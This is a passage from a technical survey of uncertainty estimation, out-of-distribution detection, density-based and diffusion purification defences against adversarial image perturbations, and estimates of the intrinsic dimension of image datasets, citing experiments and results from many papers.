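Adding bias terms softens these effects, but uncertainty still does not follow data density. D'Angelo and Henning tested ReLU networks with biases on 50 points spread over two concentric rings. A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel was uncertain in the centre and in the gap between the rings, where there were no data, but the networks were not. Narrow networks sampled with HMC behaved much like their infinitely wide counterparts, so poor approximation is unlikely to explain the result.

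Some networks avoid this failure. Cosine activations produce a kernel close to the squared exponential, much like the sine activations in Gal and Smith's example, and D'Angelo and Henning found that uncertainty in these networks grew with distance from the data. But all of these tests used only one or two input dimensions. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) name this as a limit of their evidence in an earlier version of the paper, *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*

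### Pairs of digits

The later version adds experiments on images. D'Angelo and Henning divided MNIST into five pairs of digits (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on) and trained a Gaussian process on 1,000 images from one pair at a time. They treated the labels as the numbers −1 and 1, which allows exact inference. They then checked whether the posterior variance was higher for unfamiliar images, which were either the other eight digits or pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

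The usual score for such tests is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

| Kernel | Accuracy on the trained pair | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared exponential, ℓ = 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| Squared exponential, ℓ = 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
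| Squared exponential, ℓ = 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| Wide ReLU network, one hidden layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The kernel with a theoretical link to density did not detect unfamiliar images better than the ReLU kernel. On other digits, the kernels differed by less than the standard deviation across digit pairs, which was about 0.06.

D'Angelo and Henning attribute this to distance in pixel space. Some unfamiliar images were closer to the training images than some familiar test images were, so no length scale could separate the two groups completely. The density estimate is also poor with only 1,000 points in 784 dimensions.

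The result does not fully support either side of the argument. A kernel that follows density in two dimensions gained no advantage from doing so on images, but the ReLU kernel, which does not follow density, still detected clothing almost perfectly. It may have done so partly because of brightness, since clothing fills more of the frame than a pen stroke and the ReLU kernel gives brighter images a larger prior variance. Brightness would not help against adversarial perturbations, which barely change it.

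### Periodic functions and the density of orbits

D'Angelo and Henning also argue that good generalisation can conflict with detection. They drew 35 noisy training points from a sine curve between 0 and 12.5, about two periods. A Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel became uncertain outside this range. One with a periodic kernel was just as certain many periods beyond the data as within their range, because that kernel gives two inputs a whole number of periods apart a correlation of exactly 1.

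The periodic model also performed better, with a mean squared error on test data of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the squared exponential. Its average log marginal likelihood was about 4 higher, which corresponds to odds of nearly 60 to 1 in its favour. D'Angelo and Henning explain the conflict with a standard bound on generalisation error, which penalises a model for moving far from its prior. A model moves less if its prior already contains the right structure, but the more functions the prior rules out, the fewer remain that can differ away from the data.

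They do not apply the example to images, and the following step from periodic functions to label invariance is an inference from their result. A periodic function is invariant to shifts by one period, so all inputs a whole number of periods apart form an orbit. As with the upside-down cat, uncertainty is the same along the orbit, so knowing the label at one point removes uncertainty even where there are no data. The uncertainty of an invariant model can therefore at most follow the density of orbits, which is the total probability of all inputs in an orbit.

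Suppose a common kind of cat photograph has a relative density of 1 when upright and 0.001 in each of the other three quarter-turn positions. A photograph of a rare breed of dog has 0.002 when upright and 0.000002 in each of the others. By density, the upright dog (0.002) is more familiar than the upside-down cat (0.001). But the total density over an image's orbit, the set of all four positions, is 1.003 for the cat and about 0.002 for the dog, so it is reasonable for a model that is invariant to quarter-turns to be more certain about the upside-down cat. This ranking is correct if turning a photograph never changes its label.

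A defence can still work when uncertainty does not follow data density, because Gal and Smith's theorem does not require uncertainty to track p(x). The defence depends instead on whether a perturbation moves a photograph to an orbit that the data do not cover. If a perturbed photograph of a cat is only improbable, as an upside-down one is, there is no reason for an invariant model to reject it.

The danger is that a model may have a false invariance that its training data cannot reveal. A classifier that only has to separate sixes from sevens can be invariant to half-turns without making any errors. It will then confidently label a 9 as a 6. Likewise, the periodic model would be confidently wrong if the true curve stopped repeating beyond 12.5, which the data inside the range cannot rule out.

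Trained networks may have such invariances only in part. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, rotated a handwritten 3 and found that one network's predictive entropy stayed low up to about 30 degrees either way and was high beyond that. The entropy was therefore not constant along the orbit of rotated images, although this is only one digit and predictive entropy includes aleatoric uncertainty.

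### What out-of-distribution detectors measure

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly against using a classifier to recognise unfamiliar inputs. A classifier trained on cats and dogs needs only the features that separate cats from dogs. If an aeroplane has the features typical of dogs, the classifier may confidently call it a dog.

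Detectors that use the network's confidence measure its uncertainty about which known label to assign. Others measure how far the input's features, the internal values from which the network computes the label, lie from those of the training data. Neither quantity is the probability that the input came from a different source than the training data.

Li and colleagues show that these differences matter in practice. Many ImageNet photographs belong to the training distribution but have ambiguous labels because they contain several objects. Confidence scores separated these photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only around 0.6. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, the confidence-based detectors also accepted over 60% of out-of-distribution images on average across 14 networks.

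To test the features, Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. A detector based on distance in feature space had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing, because training had not required the network to separate cats from dogs. They also trained a linear classifier directly on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar ImageNet pictures. Its AUROC on the hardest unfamiliar set stayed below 0.95, even with features from a very large model trained on internet-scale data. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a non-linear classifier might separate more of the images.

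In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian output layer on fixed features from an ImageNet network to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, the posterior narrowed and detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse, approaching the performance of a single non-Bayesian network. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty cannot be the right measure, since it would disappear with unlimited data while unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

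They also observe that convolutional networks and data augmentation are designed to keep predictions unchanged under harmless shifts, so using the same predictions to detect such shifts works against that design. Their point is close to the argument about orbits, although they do not state it in terms of density.

A defence against adversarial perturbations has a somewhat different aim from the detectors that Li and colleagues criticise. It needs to flag only the inputs on which the model would be confidently wrong, not every input from a new source. A photograph from an unfamiliar camera can go unflagged if the model labels it correctly. But this narrower aim does not help with the dogs, because the network had to give them one of its three labels, all of them wrong, and their features gave almost no indication of the error.

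### Directions in which the data never vary

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) show in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that some networks can retain epistemic uncertainty even with unlimited data, because some of their weights have no effect on any training prediction.

The corner pixels of MNIST images are always black, with a value of 0. The network multiplies its first-layer weights on these pixels by 0, so the data carry no information about those weights, and their posterior is identical to their prior. If the prior on each weight is a Gaussian with standard deviation α, changing the corner pixels by a total Euclidean distance δ shifts the input to each first-layer unit by a random amount, with standard deviation αδ across sampled networks. The networks can therefore disagree more as the image moves further from the data, at a rate set by the prior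 rather than the data.

Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same holds for any linear relation that all training inputs satisfy, so that the inputs lie in a flat subspace. For convolutional networks, the relation must hold among the small patches that the first layer processes. Li and colleagues trained only an output layer on fixed features, so their data probably constrained most of the directions that mattered.

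Such leftover randomness can make a network less accurate on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, a Bayesian network sampled with HMC was over 5 percentage points more accurate on ordinary test images than a single network at the most probable setting of its weights. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the Bayesian network was 44% accurate and the single network 69%. On MNIST, one Bayesian network did no better than random guessing on foggy or brightened digits, while an ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy. The Bayesian networks did best on digits that had been shifted, rotated, scaled or sheared. Izmailov and colleagues expect this pattern because such changes tend to preserve the linear relations among pixels, whereas noise breaks them.

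These accuracies cover all images, with no option to withhold the label. In theory, a defence needs disagreement outside the subspace, and a network that is wrong on 56% of pixelated images does little harm if it rejects them. Rejecting them would reduce coverage, though, because people can still recognise many of them.

The single most probable network, by contrast, ignores the corner pixels, because its prior pulls weights towards zero unless the data favour other values. Deep ensembles average several such networks, and according to Izmailov and colleagues, Monte Carlo dropout is also closely related to them. These methods produce little disagreement in directions where the data never vary, but a perturbation in such a direction also hardly affects their predictions, so they have in effect learned an invariance. An attacker has to use directions in which the data do vary, and there the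 proof does not guarantee any leftover uncertainty.

The proof also covers only flat subspaces, whereas the image manifold is assumed to be curved. For example, points spread over a sphere in 500 dimensions vary in all 500 directions, so no lower-dimensional flat subspace contains them. The proof therefore does not imply that networks will disagree when a point moves off the sphere.

Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that gives first-layer weights little variance in directions where the data vary little. This prior improved accuracy on corrupted images, especially noisy ones. By the same calculation, it reduces the disagreement that would reveal that an image has left the subspace. Making the network more accurate on shifted images again requires the opposite change from making it better at flagging them.

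### Networks that measure distance from the data

If ordinary networks do not become uncertain away from their training data, researchers can try to build networks that do. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) justifies this with a worst-case argument. Training data determine the labels inside the training domain, but outside it the labels could be anything. Under a broad family of scoring rules, a model best protects against the worst possible labels by using its learned prediction inside the domain and giving every class equal probability outside it. The model therefore needs some measure of how far an input is from the training data.

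This argument and the periodic example are compatible because they assume different knowledge about the labels outside the domain. Assigning equal probabilities is best if nothing is known about those labels, but a correct symmetry determines many of them. Liu and colleagues themselves call assigning equal probabilities conservative.

One formal definition of distance awareness requires uncertainty to increase with the average distance from an input to the training data. Taken literally, this can give the wrong result. If the data cover a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a point on the sphere is about 1.41 from the average training point, but the centre is only 1 away. Uncertainty would be lowest at the centre, where there are no data. The method proposed with this definition avoids the problem because it gives nearby training points the most influence.

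The method is called the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process, or SNGP. It changes an ordinary network in two ways:

- An approximate Gaussian process with a squared-exponential kernel replaces the output layer, so uncertainty increases with distance in feature space.
- Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch distances. Its purpose is to prevent feature collapse, in which the network gives familiar and unfamiliar inputs nearly the same features.

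Spectral normalisation can prevent collapse because many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If g stretches distances by a factor of at most a < 1, the block multiplies any distance by a factor between 1 − a and 1 + a. The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. For a = 0.5 and twelve blocks, the overall factor can range from 0.00024 to 130. Practical settings may not satisfy a < 1. The software library described in *probly* (2026) uses a bound of 6.0 for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

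Strict preservation of distances would also rule out exact invariance, because a shifted photograph differs from the original in pixel space and would therefore need different features. Liu and colleagues consider strict preservation impossible in practice and probably undesirable. Their theory allows a distance that reflects meaning, under which shifted copies could count as identical, but spectral normalisation does not provide such a distance. *Deep Classifiers with Label Noise Modeling and Distance Awareness* (2021) acknowledges that Euclidean distance between raw inputs may not be meaningful, and relies on training to find features between which Euclidean distance is meaningful.

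Even in feature space, SNGP's uncertainty depends on the model's predictions as well as on density. In the two-class version, each training example reduces uncertainty in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to one of the classes. An ambiguous example near the boundary between classes, with p = 0.5, therefore has a weight of 0.25, about 25 times that of a clear example with p = 0.99.

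On two-dimensional test problems, SNGP's uncertainty closely resembled that of an exact Gaussian process, while ensembles and dropout gave confident predictions far from the data. The gains on images were smaller. Liu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and used the highest class probability to detect images from two other datasets.

| Network | AUROC, house numbers (SVHN) | AUROC, other objects (CIFAR-100) |
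|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| Gaussian process output layer only | 0.964 | 0.902 |
| SNGP (with spectral normalisation) | 0.960 | 0.902 |

The new output layer accounts for the whole improvement, and preserving distances added nothing measurable on these tests. Detecting such distant images is weak evidence that SNGP would detect perturbations. Still, according to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), SNGP matches deep ensembles in calibration and out-of-distribution detection with little more computation than a single run of the network. However, it misses the disagreement between separate solutions that an ensemble can capture.

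Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU), which Mukhoti and colleagues proposed in 2021, explicitly links uncertainty to density. It also uses spectral normalisation, but then fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and treats low density under these distributions as epistemic uncertainty. Liu and colleagues find the results of DDU and similar methods on small benchmarks encouraging, but consider the methods too computationally demanding for tasks with very many classes.

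More basically, fitting the density of the features more closely can make detection worse. Li and colleagues fitted one Gaussian per class to the ImageNet features of a standard network, then gradually replaced the estimated covariances with the identity matrix. The Gaussians fitted the training features less well as a result, but detection improved at every step. They did not test a network with spectral normalisation, so the experiment does not show how well DDU's protection against feature collapse works.

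## The argument for measuring data density directly

A defence that rejects inputs on which a classifier is uncertain treats uncertainty as an indirect sign that an input is unusual. Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017), in *PixelDefend*, detect unusual inputs more directly by training a separate model of p(x) on natural images and checking how probable each input is under it. They object to using classifier uncertainty because an attacker may exploit the same mistaken assumptions that make the classifier fail. They prefer the pessimistic view that no classifier is reliable outside the training distribution.

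Measuring data density directly avoids the problem of a classifier that generalises confidently to regions without data, because a density model does not use labels. However, a strict density threshold reduces coverage, because it rejects unusual images, such as an upside-down cat, however well the classifier recognises them.

Song and colleagues used PixelCNN, a network that predicts each colour value in an image from the values before it. Multiplying the predictions gives the density of the whole image:

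p(x) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

PixelDefend trained a PixelCNN, a model that assigns a likelihood to each image, on clean CIFAR-10 photographs, then attacked a classifier by changing each pixel value by at most 8 of the 255 intensity steps. The attacked images typically had a likelihood several orders of magnitude below that of clean ones. The paper's test compares an input's likelihood with those of N training images. If T of these have a likelihood no higher than the input's, its p-value is (T + 1)/(N + 1), so an input with a lower likelihood than all 50,000 training images gets 0.00002.

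Random noise of the same size also lowered the density, although the classifier's accuracy fell only from 92% to 87%. Low density therefore shows that something has altered an image, but not that the classifier will get it wrong. Song and colleagues also point out that PixelCNN detects changes that make an image less probable much more easily than changes that make it more probable.

### A density model for each class

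Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, build the classifier itself out of density models. A generative classifier learns how images of each class are distributed and obtains the label from Bayes' rule:

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ_c p(x|c) p(c)

Their densities come from variational autoencoders, which describe an image as a function of a few hidden numbers plus Gaussian noise on the pixels.

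The division in Bayes' rule discards the overall density. If an input has a log density of −1,010 as a dog and −1,000 as a cat, the classifier is 99.995% sure of a cat, even if ordinary cats score around −100. Li, Bradshaw and Sharma therefore add three tests, which reject an input if

- its density p(x) is too low;
- its joint density with the predicted label, p(x, y), is too low;
- the output probabilities differ too much from those typical of the predicted class.

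If the density model is accurate, an input that passes the joint-density test lies close to the manifold of its predicted class. The predicted label should then be right unless the image is ambiguous, and the test on output probabilities is meant to catch such images.

On MNIST, all the classifiers were over 98% accurate on clean images. An iterated fast gradient sign attack, limited to a change of 0.3 per pixel, reduced the accuracy of four generative classifiers to between 2.3% and 29.7%. Most of the protection at this size came from rejecting inputs, since the density tests detected attacks of 0.3 or more, which visibly distort the digits. Another attack, designed to keep the Euclidean length of the change small, mostly produced digits that people would also find ambiguous. The test on output probabilities caught over 95% of these.

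The results on photographs were weaker. The fully generative classifiers were less than 50% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images, so Li, Bradshaw and Sharma used only aeroplanes and frogs for most of their experiments. On these two classes, the density tests missed perturbations of 0.1 per pixel, which people can see. Modelling the features of a conventional network instead of the pixels raised accuracy on all ten classes to about 90% and improved both robustness and detection. In most experiments the attacker knew the classifier but not the tests. When the attacks targeted both, the tests detected fewer perturbed images, but fewer of the images fooled the classifier.

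### Moving images towards dense regions

A defence can also try to repair an unusual image, a method called purification. PixelDefend goes through an image one colour value at a time. It compares all the values within 16 intensity steps of the original and chooses the one that PixelCNN rates most probable, given the values already set. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

On CIFAR-10, with attacks of up to 8 steps, PixelDefend raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy under the strongest attack from 0% to 46%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 92% to 85%. The better-known improvement from 32% to 70% compares the best earlier defence with PixelDefend attached to a classifier trained on attacked images. Song and colleagues also tried to attack the purifier and classifier together, which took about 10 hours for 100 images. The attack failed on every image because the gradients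 vanished as they passed back through the purifier.

That failure came from the attack method. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used an approximation that avoids the vanishing gradients and reduced accuracy to 9% at the same size limit. Adding PixelDefend to a classifier trained on attacked images did not make it more robust.

### What density means on a manifold

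Density is probability per unit of volume, so natural images have no ordinary density over pixel space if they lie exactly on a manifold with fewer dimensions. A circle drawn on a sheet of paper, for example, has no area. If every data point lies on the circle, the density over the sheet would have to be infinite on the circle and zero everywhere else.

One option is to measure volume along the manifold, as Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues (2025) do in *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis*. This gives a proper density for images on the manifold but none for images off it, which a defence needs to recognise. Another option is to add random noise to the images, as variational autoencoders do by design, which gives every point in pixel space a positive density.

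How well density reveals a perturbation then depends on the amount of noise. Suppose a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, with 150,528 values, has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in nearly as many off-manifold directions. The noise alone makes the log density vary between photographs with a standard deviation of about 274. Shifting every value by one intensity step in an off-manifold direction lowers the log density by about 75,000 if σ is one step, by 750 if σ is ten steps, and by only 190 if σ is twenty steps, which is within the ordinary variation. In this model the average drop depends only on the length of the perturbation, so random noise lowers the density as much as an attack of the same length, as happened with PixelCNN. An attacker can also avoid the drop by cancelling some of the noise already in the photograph.

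The way a model smooths its training data also matters. Kernel density estimation puts a bump on each training point, and the bumps spread off the manifold in every direction. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, instead learn the slope of the log density. Farghly and colleagues argue that any smoothing during training therefore acts on the log density. Suppose the log density falls with the square of the distance r from a flat manifold. Averaging it over nearby points replaces r² with r² plus a constant, and the constant disappears when the density is rescaled to a total probability of 1, so the density falls as steeply off the manifold as before. Farghly and colleagues prove this for flat manifolds and prove an approximate version for curved ones.

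Farghly and colleagues also found that models trained on the same data generated images along different manifolds under different kinds of smoothing. A finite set of photographs does not determine a unique manifold, so a defence based on such a model depends partly on the choice of smoothing.

### Density depends on the encoding

The density of an image also depends on which numbers represent it. If an invertible function f turns the encoding x into z = f(x), the change-of-variables formula gives the new density:

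p_Z(f(x)) = p_X(x) / |det J(x)|

Here J is the matrix of derivatives of f, and its determinant is the factor by which f stretches volume near x. Suppose one brightness value between 0 and 1 has density p(x) = 2x.

- Encoded as x, the value 0.2 has density 0.4 and the value 0.8 has density 1.6.
- Encoded as z = x⁴, the same two values have densities 12.5 and 0.78.

The re-encoding changes neither the data nor their probabilities, but it reverses which value has the higher density. With z = x², every value would have density 1, so a density threshold could not distinguish them.

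Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, prove that a suitable re-encoding can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. A re-encoding can even swap the densities of two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. They argue that whether an image is an anomaly should not depend on its encoding, so using a density threshold requires justifying the choice of encoding, even if the density model is perfect.

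One of their examples uses ordinary pixel colours. Nearly all pixels are various shades of black, which together occupy a volume of 1,000 in colour space. About one in a thousand is white and falls in a volume of 1. Both groups have a density of about 0.001, so no threshold separates them, although most people would call the white pixels the odd ones out. (The paper gives the share of white pixels as 1001⁻³, but the two densities match only if it is 1/1001.)

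Even if the size limit on adversarial perturbations singles out pixel values as the right encoding, it does not imply that pixel density measures how natural an image is. The choice of encoding can also matter for very small changes. For example, brightening every value in a uniformly mid-grey photograph by one intensity step lowers its log density by about 3,500 more when pixel values are encoded as z = x⁴ than when they are left as x.

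Whether an image lies on the manifold does not depend on the encoding, because an invertible function maps points off the manifold to points off the new manifold. The objection therefore does not affect the original assumption behind these defences. It applies again once noise turns the manifold into a density that a model can estimate. Le Lan and Dinh assume a positive density everywhere because even slight Gaussian noise makes any two image datasets overlap.

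The ratio of two densities also does not depend on the encoding, because the Jacobian determinant cancels. A generative classifier's labels are therefore independent of the encoding, since it chooses them by comparing p(x|y) between classes, but its density thresholds still depend on the encoding. A detector can remove this dependence by dividing p(x) by a background density that describes anomalies. The designer then has to specify in advance what anomalies look like, which is hard when an attacker chooses them.

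### Higher likelihood for unfamiliar images

Density models can fail in practice even on images that are obviously unfamiliar. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a flow model, on several datasets. Glow transforms images invertibly into Gaussian noise and computes their density with the change-of-variables formula. Nalisnick and colleagues report −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower score means a higher density.

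| Training data | Test images from the same source | Images from another source |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST digits) |

The gap in the CIFAR-10 row adds up over the 3,072 values in an image, so the model gives an average house-number image about 3,300 bits more log density than an average CIFAR-10 test image. The same thing happened with PixelCNN and variational autoencoders, and with models trained on faces or ImageNet. But a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher density than house-number images.

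The determinant term in Glow's density was higher for the house numbers, but it cannot be the whole explanation for the anomaly, which persisted in versions of Glow whose determinant is the same for every image. Nalisnick and colleagues explain the anomaly in these versions by the means and variances of the datasets and the curvature of the model's log density.

A Gaussian model of 3,072 independent values, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, shows how variance can have this effect. The density is highest where all the values are 0, but practically every sample lies about 55 units from that point because there is so little volume near it. Unfamiliar data with half the standard deviation lie closer to the centre, so their log density under the model is about 1,660 bits higher than that of the model's own samples.

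This suggests using a typicality test, which rejects inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low. Such a test would catch the unfamiliar data in the Gaussian example. But the re-encoding argument applies to it too, and an attacker can evade it by keeping the density within the normal range.

The anomaly also matters for small perturbations. A typical image of a house number has a log density about 3,300 bits above a threshold that accepts ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs. If natural photographs of simple scenes have similarly high densities, a perturbation can greatly lower the density of such a photograph without triggering rejection.

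Researchers still disagree about what causes the anomaly. Le Lan and Dinh blame the unstated choice of encoding. A concurrent paper they discuss assumes that the datasets do not overlap and attributes the anomaly to errors in the estimated densities. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reproduced the anomaly with Glow and found it strongest when the training images are more complex than the unfamiliar ones.

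*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still treats the problem as open and lists several proposed corrections. One subtracts a measure of the image's complexity. Another compares several density models and penalises disagreement between them, which reintroduces epistemic uncertainty into a method meant to replace it. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) approaches the problem through entropy.

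Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) defend likelihood in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, attributing its failures to properties of pixel space. When they used a diffusion model to estimate density over the features of a pre-trained network, detection was about as good as with the best other methods. This fits Le Lan and Dinh's argument, because choosing a good feature space adds prior knowledge. The result doesn't show that density in that space reveals adversarial perturbations, since an attacker can target the features too.

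Li and colleagues, whose criticism of out-of-distribution detectors was covered in the previous section, reject generative models as a principled solution. In one of their examples, the model with the correct mean fits the data perfectly, but detection is best when the model's mean is infinitely far from the correct one. They also found that a diffusion transformer, a modern image generator, can fail badly at detection.

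### Purification with diffusion models

Diffusion models revived purification after PixelDefend. Nie and colleagues proposed the best-known version, DiffPure, in 2022. It first mixes the input with Gaussian noise n:

x_t = √a · x + √(1 − a) · n

The number a falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise increases. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and a classifier labels the result. The added noise is meant to mask the perturbation while leaving enough of the picture to reconstruct. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, object that part of the perturbation survives in the noisy image. They blur the input instead and let a diffusion model restore the detail. They also report that rounding attacked ImageNet pictures to ordinary pixel values was enough to restore 38% accuracy, so high accuracy on a fixed set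 of attacked images is weak evidence that a purifier works.

Nie and colleagues reported that DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images. In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) cite two later evaluations with stronger attacks that found 46.84% and 45.83%, and a third that controlled DiffPure's randomness and found 16.8%. Their own experiments separate the effect of randomness from other effects. The perturbation size limit was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

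| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0% | 67.2% |
| Purifier draws fresh noise | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Fresh noise, attack averages over many draws | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Attack and test use the same noise | 23.7% | 29.5% |

On CIFAR-10, about 48 of the 71.9 percentage points therefore depended on the attacker not knowing the noise. Perturbations computed for different sets of draws had an average correlation of only 0.08. Averaging over draws improved the attack, but the resulting perturbations still had a correlation of only 0.17 with the best perturbation for a given draw.

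Liu and Wei count only the accuracy with shared noise as genuine robustness. This is a strict standard, since a real attacker usually can't predict the noise. But an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets a new draw of the noise each time. A perturbed image that succeeds on 40% of draws has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The right figure depends on how many attempts the attacker has and how serious each failure is.

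In the CIFAR-10 experiments, purification increased the average Euclidean distance between attacked images and their clean originals from 1.08 to 3.64, so the remaining robustness does not come from recovering the original photograph. Purification did bring the attacked images as a group closer to the distribution of clean ones, but the size of this effect did not reliably predict robustness.

Compression predicted accuracy under attack much better. With the noise fixed, the purifier moved slightly different versions of an image towards a common point, shrinking a neighbourhood's radius from 1.00 to 0.24. The location of that point depended heavily on the noise, which is why purified images could end up far from the original. Accuracy under attack was 0.1% when the purifier kept 55% of the length of a small random change, 23.7% when it kept 23%, and 43.0% when it kept 18%.

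Liu and Wei explain the compression with a Gaussian model of images. A step of size h up the slope of the log density multiplies a deviation from the mean by 1 − h/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the data in that direction. If σ is 1 along the manifold and 0.1 off it, and h is 0.005, then after ten steps 95% of a deviation along the manifold remains, but only 0.1% of a deviation off it. Measurements on real diffusion models broadly followed this pattern but differed in detail from the Gaussian prediction. Purification therefore moves images back towards the manifold, but it leaves a perturbation along the manifold almost unchanged.

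## Do images lie on a manifold, and do adversarial perturbations leave it?

Purification and rejection both assume that natural images lie near a manifold and that attacks push them off it. Researchers test the first assumption by estimating an image dataset's intrinsic dimension, the number of independent directions in which an image can change and still be natural. The second assumption is harder to test because researchers need to know where the manifold is as well as how many dimensions it has.

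### Estimates from neighbouring images

The oldest kind of estimate uses distances between neighbouring images. If data fill a d-dimensional region evenly, the number of points within a distance r of a given image is proportional to rᵈ. Doubling the distance multiplies this number by four on a surface and by about a trillion in 40 dimensions. In many dimensions, an image's nearest neighbours are therefore all nearly the same distance from it.

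The maximum-likelihood estimator turns this into a formula. If Tⱼ is the distance from an image to its j-th nearest neighbour, and k is the number of neighbours, the estimate is

d̂ = [ (1/(k − 1)) Σⱼ log(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹, with j running from 1 to k − 1.

Three neighbours at distances 5, 7 and 10 give an estimate of 1.9. Three at distances 10.0, 10.2 and 10.4 give 34.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied this estimator to whole datasets.

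| Dataset | Values per image | Estimate with 3 neighbours | Estimate with 20 neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 7 | 13 |
| SVHN | 3,072 | 9 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 43 |

They checked the method on 10,000 pictures of basenji dogs from a generator that computes each picture from 128 random numbers. When some of these numbers are fixed, the dimension can be no higher than the count left free. With 8 numbers free, the estimate was 6 using 3 neighbours and 12 using 20 neighbours. The corresponding estimates were 20 and 32 with 64 numbers free, and 20 and 31 with all 128 free. Either the generator makes little use of the extra numbers, or the estimates stop rising at around 30 even when the true dimension is higher. The ImageNet estimates are in the same range, so ImageNet's true dimension could be much higher than 43.

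A second check suggests that the estimates are too low. Pope and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 images so that their intrinsic dimension was at least a known number. The estimate using five neighbours was 28 for 256 noise dimensions and 197 for 2,560. Pope and colleagues expected underestimates, because differences between the images can still outweigh the noise. Results from other estimators also varied, at 7, 11 and 96 for the original CIFAR-10 images.

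The underlying problem is too little data. Halving the typical distance between neighbours in 40 dimensions takes about a trillion times as many images. With realistic datasets, the nearest neighbours are so far away that the curvature and edges of the manifold distort the estimate. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) found that the underestimation grows drastically with the true dimension. For this reason, researchers usually treat such estimates as lower bounds.

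Even comparisons between estimates of intrinsic dimension can mislead. Schulte and Rügamer prove that a function that stretches distances by at most a fixed factor cannot increase intrinsic dimension. Nearly all network layers are such functions, but neighbour-based estimates typically rise through a network's early layers. This rise therefore cannot reflect changes in the true dimension, even if the estimates have a constant bias.

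### Estimates from diffusion models

Newer estimators examine how a diffusion model removes noise. If a little noise is added to an image on the manifold, a good model can remove the part that points off the manifold, because natural images do not vary in those directions. It cannot remove the part along the manifold, which leads to another plausible image. Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025) show in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* that, if the manifold has no thickness, the squared error left after the best possible denoising, divided by the noise variance, equals the intrinsic dimension.

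On an artificial 128-dimensional surface in a 256-dimensional space, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the dimension was off by about 80, while the denoising estimates were off by less than 5. But on a 32-dimensional torus, the maximum-likelihood estimate was off by about 3 and the denoising estimates by between 4 and 29, depending on the network and the amount of noise.

Real images also scatter around any smooth manifold. If this scatter has standard deviation τ in each off-manifold direction and the added noise has standard deviation σ, then Yeats and colleagues show that the remaining error is at least

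d + (D − d) τ²/(σ² + τ²),

where D is the number of pixel values. The effect is large for photographs. Take d = 40 and D = 150,528, and suppose the only scatter is the rounding of pixel values to whole intensity steps. If rounding acts like independent noise, its standard deviation is 0.29 steps. The formula then gives about 165 when σ is ten steps and about 11,600 when σ is one step. Grain from the camera sensor would raise both numbers. The measured dimension of a photograph therefore depends strongly on the scale of measurement, and attacks that change pixels by only a few steps operate at a scale where this matters.

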